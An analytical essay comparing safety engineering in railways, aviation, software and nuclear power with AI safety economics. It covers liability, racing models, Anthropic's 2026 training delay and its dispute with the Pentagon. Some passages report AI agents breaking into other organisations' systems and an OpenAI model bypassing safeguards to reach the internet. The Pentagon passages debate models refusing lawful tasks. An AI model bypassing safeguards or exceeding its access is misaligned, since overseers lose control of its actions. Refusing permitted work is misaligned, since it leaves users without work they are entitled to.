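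Block signalling divides a line into sections and allows only one train in each. Before that, a signalman let a train go a fixed time after the previous one, without knowing whether the previous one had broken down out of sight. The effect on traffic depended on the length of the sections. At 40 miles an hour a train takes six minutes to clear a four-mile section, so a line that had been sending trains every five minutes would carry fewer. With two-mile sections, the next train could follow after about three minutes. The railway could then run more trains, more safely, but would have to pay for twice as many signal boxes as with four-mile sections.

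### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

American regulators decided in 1953 that twin-engine airliners should normally stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed the aircraft can fly on one engine. That ruled out the direct routes across most oceans. Jet engines failed far less often than piston engines, and in 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to approve routes up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and extended it further in later years. Pilots and airlines call these rules ETOPS.

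To get the longer limit, an airline needs a suitable aircraft and its own approval, which covers crew training and maintenance. The manufacturer has to show that engines of that type rarely shut down in flight, using records from the world fleet or, for a new type, an extensive test programme. Equipment such as the fire suppression in the cargo hold has to last for the longest diversion with 15 minutes to spare. One maintenance rule restricts the same mechanic from doing the same job on both engines, because that practice led to the airliner out of Miami losing oil from all three of its engines. After approval, airlines keep reporting shutdowns, and the regulator can act if the rate rises.

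The FAA's limits on engine shutdowns get stricter as the permitted diversion gets longer. The last column below shows the chance that either engine stops during an eight-hour flight, multiplied by the chance that the other stops during the longest permitted diversion.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 100,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 5 | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
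| 180 minutes | 2 | 1 in 52 million |
| 330 minutes | 1 | 1 in 114 million |

Under these assumptions, the aircraft that are allowed to fly farthest from an airport are also the least likely to lose both engines. Because both engines have to fail, halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter. Doubling the diversion time only doubles the risk. The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, which is why the rule about mechanics matters, though contaminated fuel could also stop both.

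The FAA's decision to let twin-engine aircraft fly direct ocean routes is probably the clearest case of measured safety turning into something a customer can use. Airlines could now fly these routes with twins, which burn less fuel than four-engine aircraft. The aircraft could already physically cross the Atlantic, so the gain came partly from the FAA lifting its own ban. But the ban had a reason, and passengers would soon have stopped flying with an airline that crossed oceans with unreliable engines.

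### Google's error budgets

Google runs its online services on a similar principle, described in *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book its engineers published in 2016. The managers of a service set a target, such as 99.9 per cent of requests succeeding each quarter, and monitoring software that the developers don't control measures the service's actual performance. The difference between the target and 100 per cent is the error budget. While some of it remains, the developers can release new features. Once they have used it up, they normally release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

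A service that receives a billion requests a quarter and has a 99.9 per cent success target has an error budget of a million failed requests. A bad release that causes 200,000 failures uses a fifth of that budget. This gives developers who want to release faster a reason to test more carefully, and nobody has to argue about whether a release is too risky.

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* argues that a service should be reliable enough for its users, but not much more. A person whose phone connection works 99 per cent of the time can't tell a 99.99 per cent service from a 99.999 per cent one, so the extra reliability costs money and delays features without helping anyone. One internal Google service, Chubby, was so reliable that engineers elsewhere in the company built systems that assumed it would never fail. When Chubby did better than its target for a quarter, its operators deliberately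 switched it off for a while to expose those systems.

All of this is consistent with the view that safety is an added cost, since it treats reliability and speed as a trade-off. But measuring reliability also lets teams release quickly without guessing, which is closer to the view that safety is part of a system's capability.

### What the DORA surveys found

DORA, a research programme that Google now owns, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade about how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how many changes cause a failure and how quickly the team recovers. In the 2017 survey, the best-performing group released 46 times as often as the worst and had a failure rate about a fifth as high, which suggests that caution and speed are not simply opposed.

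One likely reason is the size of each release. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, a release of 50 changes has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one, and the team then has to work out which change caused it. Releasing the changes one at a time produces just as many faults, but each is easy to find and undo. Automated tests make such frequent releases practical, and they save time as well as improving safety.

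Teams that release software more often don't always have lower failure rates. In DORA's 2024 results, one group released more often than another but had twice the failure rate, 20 per cent compared with 10. The surveys also rely on what people report about their own teams, and a well-run company may be both fast and stable without either causing the other.

AI coding tools have somewhat weakened the relationship between speed and stability. DORA estimated in 2024 that when a team's use of AI rose by 25 per cent, its delivery slowed by 1.5 per cent and became 7.2 per cent less stable. In the 2025 survey, when about 90 per cent of respondents were using AI at work, greater use was associated with faster delivery but still with less stability. DORA's researchers suspect that teams have learned to produce more changes than their testing and review can yet handle. However, a study by He and colleagues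 found no rise in reverted changes at the company that doubled its output, which suggests, though from only one company, that the loss of stability isn't inevitable.

### Certifying flight software

Aviation also has a safety process that adds almost nothing to what the product does. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard aviation authorities accept for airliner software. It sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and must meet 71 objectives. Level D, for minor effects, has 26, and Level E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety, has none.

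The objectives are mostly about evidence. Developers have to connect every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and explain any code that no requirement calls for. At Level A, people who didn't do the work have to verify much of it.

Level A software must also meet a demanding standard of test coverage. Suppose the brakes on an aircraft's wings may open only if the wheels are on the ground, the throttle is idle and the pilot has armed the system. The tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. Testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, this method needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024, but a flight control system contains thousands of such decisions.

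In 2000, Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson measured how much time this kind of coverage took on the control software of a small scientific satellite. It accounted for about 40 per cent of the total testing time and found important errors that ordinary functional tests had missed. But if the code had contained no errors, the tests would not have changed how the satellite behaved. Certification mainly gives the developer knowledge, along with permission to sell the product.

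DO-178C is limited to checking code against requirements. Other parts of certification are supposed to establish that the requirements are safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that met its requirements pushed their noses down in response to a single faulty sensor.

### Nuclear construction costs

A nuclear power station's containment building is designed to keep radioactive material in if the reactor is damaged, but it doesn't increase the station's electricity output. Like a catalytic converter, it mostly protects people other than the owner. The containment building at Three Mile Island did its job in 1979, when about half the core melted but little radioactivity escaped.

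American reactors became much more expensive to build from the late 1960s on, and researchers disagree about how much of that came from safety rules. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. Regulators often changed the rules while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redesign and rebuild finished work while paying interest on their loans.

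Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke the costs down in more detail in 2020 and traced 72 per cent of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than to the reactor or the concrete. They concluded that safety requirements were important but far from the only cause. Workers also got less done per hour, and later plants of the same design often cost more than the first, although one would expect them to cost less.

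The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because rule changes cause redesign and extra supervision, which accountants record as indirect expenses. The accounts differ on how much of that work regulators caused and how much came from poor management, which is hard to determine from old cost records.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for nuclear reactors in seven countries in 2016 and found that South Korea's had fallen over time. South Korea also has safety rules, but it built the same few designs repeatedly. So safety rules don't always make costs rise sharply, though changing them halfway through construction may.

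Charles Komanoff, who studied the American nuclear plants in 1981, gave a reason why regulators kept tightening safety standards. If a country goes from 20 reactors to 100 and will tolerate only the same total number of accidents, each reactor has to become five times safer. But where safety requirements made a reactor too expensive and a utility burned coal instead, the air pollution probably killed more people than the reactor would have.

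### Waymo's crash record and its freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars are the closest thing AI has to the twin-engine rules. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, and without its safety record it would have struggled to persuade cities to let it grow.

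Even so, on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a closed construction area and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

The injury record and the ban are compatible. The record is an average over ordinary driving, most of it in cities, while the regulator was worried about a particular situation on a fast road. A car can have very few crashes and still fail to respond properly when a police car blocks the way. In the terms of the bridge dispute, California added a load to those Waymo had measured and handled very well.

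Even 270 million miles is a small sample for fatal crashes. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so the early miles are evidence about older versions of the system.

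### Why some safeguards pay and others don't

Better brakes and more reliable engines let operators do more, because the danger they reduced was already limiting operations. Nobody could run a 60-mile-an-hour train that needed a mile to stop, so better brakes allowed trains to run faster. By contrast, a containment building doesn't raise the limit on a reactor's output, and more testing improves flight software only if it finds a fault.

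The need for legal permission makes it harder to distinguish capability from added cost. An uncertified airliner can't carry passengers, so in one sense DO-178C extends what the software can do as much as ETOPS does for an engine. One way to separate the two is to ask what operators would still want without a regulator. A railway would keep its brakes, an airline most of its engine maintenance, and a software company its automated tests. Some manufacturers would drop much of the paperwork for DO-178C, and the owner of a remote reactor might be tempted to save money on the containment building.

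It also matters whether the operator itself benefits from a safety measure. Early in the twentieth century, an engineer on the Missouri Pacific calculated the cost of putting guard rails on the railway's roughly 10,000 bridges. The interest alone would have been about $80,000 a year, and he concluded that the guard rails wouldn't pay for themselves even if they prevented every wreck. He counted only the railway's own savings, a practice that liability rules can change.

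AI safeguards fall into both groups. A checker that lets a shop trust its AI agent to refund laptops is like a brake, while a filter that blocks questions about weapons is more like a containment building. But two things make the older industries' methods harder to copy for AI.

AI failures are harder to predict. Engineers can estimate an engine's shutdown rate because thousands of nearly identical engines do the same job for years. A developer may replace an AI model within months, while users keep finding new things to do with it and some deliberately try to make it fail. Error budgets are also harder to apply to AI because some errors go unnoticed. Google can count most failed web requests because they appear in the server's records, but a wrongly refused refund looks just like a correct refusal, so the shop can't tell how much of its error budget it has used. Nor do error budgets suit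 catastrophic failures, because no sensible budget would allow a set number of them per quarter.

The specifications for AI systems are also less complete. Bridge engineers took decades to add derailed trains and wind to the list of things a bridge must survive, and that list is short compared with what people expect of a general-purpose assistant. DO-178C assumes that developers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but no particular weight in a neural network corresponds to "don't reveal a customer's address".

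Nineteenth-century railways tested a new bridge by parking as many locomotives on it as would fit. Aldrich explains that engineers gave this up because it showed only that the bridge could hold that load, and it could strain the metal enough to weaken it. They could do without the test because they had learned to calculate what each part would bear. AI developers can't yet do the equivalent calculation for a model, so they still depend heavily on tests of this kind.

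## Who pays for failures, and how competition changes the answer

The Missouri Pacific engineer who rejected guard rails did not count passengers' losses in a wreck beyond what the railway had to pay them. Losses like these are externalities, and economists have two classic remedies for them. Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to other people. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a week at a nearby laundry, and a filter would cost the factory $40 a week. The owner has no reason to buy the filter until the government charges him $100 a week for the smoke. The government has to know roughly how much damage the smoke does, because if it set the tax at $30 a week, paying the tax would be cheaper than buying the filter.

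Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the two businesses might solve the problem themselves. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter, because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the laundry can pay for the filter and still be $60 a week better off. The factory gets a filter either way, and the law only determines who pays for it. This works if bargaining costs little, but Coase stressed that it is often expensive. If the smoke harmed 10,000 households instead of one laundry, they probably couldn't negotiate with the factory.

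### The refund agent when customers bear the losses

In the earlier arithmetic, the refund agent was right 97 per cent of the time, each error cost the shop $200, and the checker turned a loss of $1.15 per request into earnings of $3.65. Now suppose customers bear the $200 and nothing else changes. The shop earns 0.97 × $5 = $4.85 per request without the checker but $4.25 with it, because the shop still pays for the checker and for the employee's time on correct decisions that the checker wrongly flags.

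The checker that made the agent profitable now costs the shop 60 cents per request, although it catches as many errors as before. It cuts customers' losses from $6.00 to $0.60 per request, but that saving doesn't appear in the shop's accounts.

| Share of each loss the shop bears | Shop's earnings, unchecked | Shop's earnings, checked | Customers' losses, unchecked | Customers' losses, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
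| 100% | −$1.15 | $3.65 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $3.95 | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| 10% | $4.25 | $4.19 | $5.40 | $0.54 |
| 0% | $4.85 | $4.25 | $6.00 | $0.60 |

In every row, the shop and its customers together lose $1.15 per request without the checker and gain $3.65 with it. But the shop does better with the checker only if it bears more than about 11 per cent of the loss, or $22 per error. Whether a check pays for itself therefore depends on who bears the loss as well as on how often the agent is wrong. Two managers with identical agents and checkers could honestly disagree about whether the checker is an overhead or an essential part of the product if only one of them is accountable to customers for mistakes.

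Coase's solution is possible in principle. The checker saves the average customer $5.40 per request and costs the shop 60 cents, so customers would pay slightly more for a kettle from a shop that used a checker. But few people choosing a kettle know how often the shop's agent makes mistakes, and a shop that advertised its checker would have to convince them that it worked.

### How liability, insurance and regulation move the loss

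If courts make the shop pay customers $200 for every error, the shop is back in the top row of the table and will buy the checker. But customers have to make a claim, and if only one wronged customer in ten does, an error costs the shop $20 on average, just too little to justify the checker. An ombudsman who made complaining free and easy might raise the share who claim to one in five, and the checker would then pay for itself. Or courts could award $2,000 for each successful claim to make up for the nine customers who never complained.

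Liability for accidents often depends on fault. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that somebody is at fault for skipping a precaution if it would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. By this test, a shop would be at fault for skipping a 60-cent check that prevents $5.40 of losses. A shop that used the checker would owe nothing for the errors that still got through, so customers would bear those losses.

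Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to face liability of this kind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as saying that companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them. But Amodei and thezvi both think liability isn't enough by itself.

One reason a developer may spend too little on safety is that it can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year and halves the risk would save society $5 million a year but the developer only $500,000, so the developer won't buy it.

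Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer has to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium is $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it, and the safeguard pays for itself. Insurers also have a reason to inspect what they insure. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own engineers to examine customers' boilers at a time when boilers often exploded.

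However, an insurer needs to estimate the risk. Boiler insurers could learn from many burst boilers, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. If insurers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will charge both the same premium, and insurance will then weaken the incentive to be careful.

Regulators can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt, as they did with the catalytic converter. In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating the most capable AI models somewhat like aircraft, with technical inspections before release. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, outside testers would examine the models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more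 than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller developer could still cause serious damage, especially as dangerous models become cheaper to train, so Anthropic suggests reviewing the thresholds every year.

### Why a small safety cost can lose customers

A rule that binds every developer also protects the careful ones from being undercut. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes how, without such a rule, a company whose safety training makes its model worse at something can lose the customers who care about it to rivals with otherwise equally capable models. Leike worries about even a 10 per cent alignment tax because programmers who reach a model over the internet can switch suppliers easily. Even a monopolist would have some reason to avoid the loss in performance, since customers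 will pay less for a less useful model.

Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it at home, which would have attracted users even if its restrictions had been identical.

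Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date, which roughly match Leike's three taxes. If the first developer to reach some threshold gains control of everything, a project that finishes 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI spreads gradually through the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but a small difference in running costs could decide which systems people use. A safety measure that delays a system by months but adds nothing to its running costs would therefore be disastrous in the first situation and make little difference in the second.

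Kokotajlo also considers a more general worry, that some unaligned systems will always cut corners that aligned ones won't, and so outcompete them. He notes that cutting corners may gain them very little, in which case the worry applies only where competition is extremely intense.

### How the required safety spending changes

The amount of safety work a technology needs can change as the technology becomes more powerful, so the safety tax may not be the fixed percentage assumed so far. A safety tax function gives the investment in safety required at each level of capability.

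Some safety problems need little further spending once somebody finds a solution. Engineers who had learned to build with fire-resistant materials could use them in much larger buildings without solving the problem again. In computer security, by contrast, each new kind of software gives attackers something new to exploit, so defenders have to keep spending. Many problems fall between the two, needing heavy spending for a period and then a smaller amount permanently.

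| Total invested in capability | Safety investment needed (invented figures) | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | 5% |
| $1 billion | $300 million | 30% |
| $10 billion | $400 million | 4% |

If competition allows developers to spend no more than 10 per cent on safety, they can manage the first and last stages without help and need an agreement or a law only for the middle one. The competition problem therefore looks easier to solve than if they always had to spend 30 per cent, but developers have to recognise the expensive stage when they reach it. Amodei seems to think they have reached it. He justified slowing down in November by calling this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

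In practice, more spending on safety usually reduces the risk without eliminating it, so no curve separates safe levels of spending from unsafe ones. Researchers also disagree widely about how hard the problem is for AI, so their estimates of the spending needed at any stage could differ by a factor of ten or more.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, works out mathematically how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. It makes these assumptions:

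- Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one matters.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.
- Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

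Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The rival can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the rival when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without making it better for the rival to overtake.

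With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can't go above a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.4. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe, because the rival would rather the leader won safely than win dangerously itself.

The paper's main result is that enmity and extra teams can both increase the danger. Extra teams tend to shrink the leading team's advantage. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best of two teams leads the runner-up by a third on average, and the best of five by a sixth. The researchers were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know it is slightly behind can't work out how much safety it would have to give up to win.

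These conclusions depend heavily on assuming that only the first AI matters. Companies sell one model after another, and a company whose product causes a scandal may lose its customers to a slower rival. The conclusions also depend on assuming that safety always slows a team down. If better checking helped a team find its mistakes sooner, the most careful team might also be the fastest, as seems to be true of some software teams.

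### Whether buyers reward safety

Defenders of the constitutive view reply that people who make the competition argument underestimate how much companies want reliable AI, and that developers can't sell a model nobody dares to use. Something like this happened in September 2026, when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its own researchers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Companies already had good reasons to worry about buying such a model, since AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each broken into other organisations' systems in the preceding months.

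A reputation for safety may also help with recruitment. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that rivals become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. But thezvi suspects some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job, which would give rivals a false impression of how much those practices matter.

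Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days and its share price was already volatile, so one day's rise is weak evidence that investors value safety.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where competition defeated self-regulation. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations. The market eventually punished Boeing. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost the company around $20 billion. An executive who had foreseen this would surely have paid for a safer design, but the airlines that ordered the aircraft couldn't see the fault before the two crashes.

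Even buyers who can see how well a product works have little reason to pay for a filter that stops strangers from making weapons.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to WPXI, he called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about half its lead.

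OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September under more pressure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that one of OpenAI's internal models had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic is using the time to move well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring while smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A hundred people do about 12 person-years of work in six weeks. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing systems that make its model weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

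Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Amodei wrote that holding back models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Holding back a finished model may well cost the company more than the training delay, because the model earns nothing while rivals catch up.

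The training delay by itself probably won't slow AI progress much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is likely small partly because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them in January.

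Another of Amodei's measures could have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. These delays add up across successive models. The forecasts for such waiting periods assume that developers keep observing them as AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
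|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges.

The estimate of two or three days of lost progress suggests that a developer can put a hundred people on safety for six weeks without falling far behind technically, though it doesn't measure lost sales. Someone who accepts the competition argument could still say that this is about as much progress as a company will voluntarily give up. But the work was only partly meant to buy time for the rest of the world. If it makes the weights harder to steal, it is useful even if progress doesn't slow at all.

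Lifland considers Anthropic's measures helpful but far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States isn't far enough ahead of China to slow down alone. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

### Brakes, accelerators and rival governments

China's vice-premier Ding Xuexiang expressed the constitutive view at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, when he said that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes aren't under control. His argument, like the one for continuous brakes on railways, is that better control lets people go faster.

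President Trump has mostly treated restrictions as a handicap. Homeland Security News Wire reports that he rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He prefers voluntary measures, and several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, have signed an agreement with him to police their own models.

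The two governments' policies differ less clearly than these remarks do. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, but much of that assessment covers politically forbidden content, which has little to do with whether anyone can control the system. Chinese companies are also trying hard to catch up with American ones. Trump's remark leaves room for safeguards that companies choose for themselves, so he is objecting mainly to compulsory ones.

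Ding's comparison works best for harms that fall on the country building the AI. A driver has a strong reason to want good brakes because he is in the car. If a Chinese or American model helps criminals attack hospitals elsewhere, the harm is more like exhaust, and neither government has as much reason to pay for preventing it. Pigou's tax isn't available because no authority can tax both countries. That leaves the bargaining Coase described, which between governments means a treaty. Having only a few parties helps, but each would need to be able to check that the others were complying.

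### A safeguard that the Pentagon treated as a defect

In January 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) adopted an AI strategy that prioritized speed. The strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and required AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI developer to put models on the department's classified networks. But Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

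In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defends these two restrictions in different ways. His main argument against autonomous weapons is that today's AI isn't reliable enough and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the department to make it more reliable, and accepted that such weapons might one day be essential. This applies the constitutive view to weapons, because the restriction covers something the product can't yet do to an acceptable standard.

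He objects that AI surveillance could assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a detailed picture of anyone's life and so threaten people's liberties. He doesn't claim that Claude would be bad at it. The people affected have no part in the contract, so the restriction protects them from an externality. A more reliable model would weaken the case for the first restriction and might strengthen the case for the second.

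The department wanted to decide for itself which functions are safe for its AI tools. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the dispute as partly about whether the department or a private company makes that decision. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation barred military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

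Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California set one aside because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a law with a broader definition of risk.

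National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but ruled that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports.

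The appeals court's majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A commander whose planning software refuses an order mid-operation has a reliability problem, whatever the reason. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that suppliers who keep control over lawful military uses create uncertainty about whether their products will work when the armed forces need them.

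The evidence for this danger was limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates. It also cited tasks Claude had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

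The Pentagon and Anthropic both wanted a dependable system, but they defined dependable differently. The Pentagon wanted a model that would do any lawful task, and Claude failed that standard because of its restrictions. Anthropic considered a model defective if it would operate an autonomous weapon before it could do so reliably. They also had different harms in mind. When a model refuses a legitimate task, the military bears the consequences, whereas a mistaken attack or mass surveillance may harm people who had no say in what the model was required to do.

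Anthropic says the designation it received over two restrictions has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a far greater loss than a lower benchmark score. The appeals court doubted that the designation had harmed the company so badly, since its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. Anthropic could have lost that business and still risen in value if other customers didn't mind the restrictions, or even liked them.

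The ruling could affect suppliers with no interest in AI safety. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company a risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could do the same to any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

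Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
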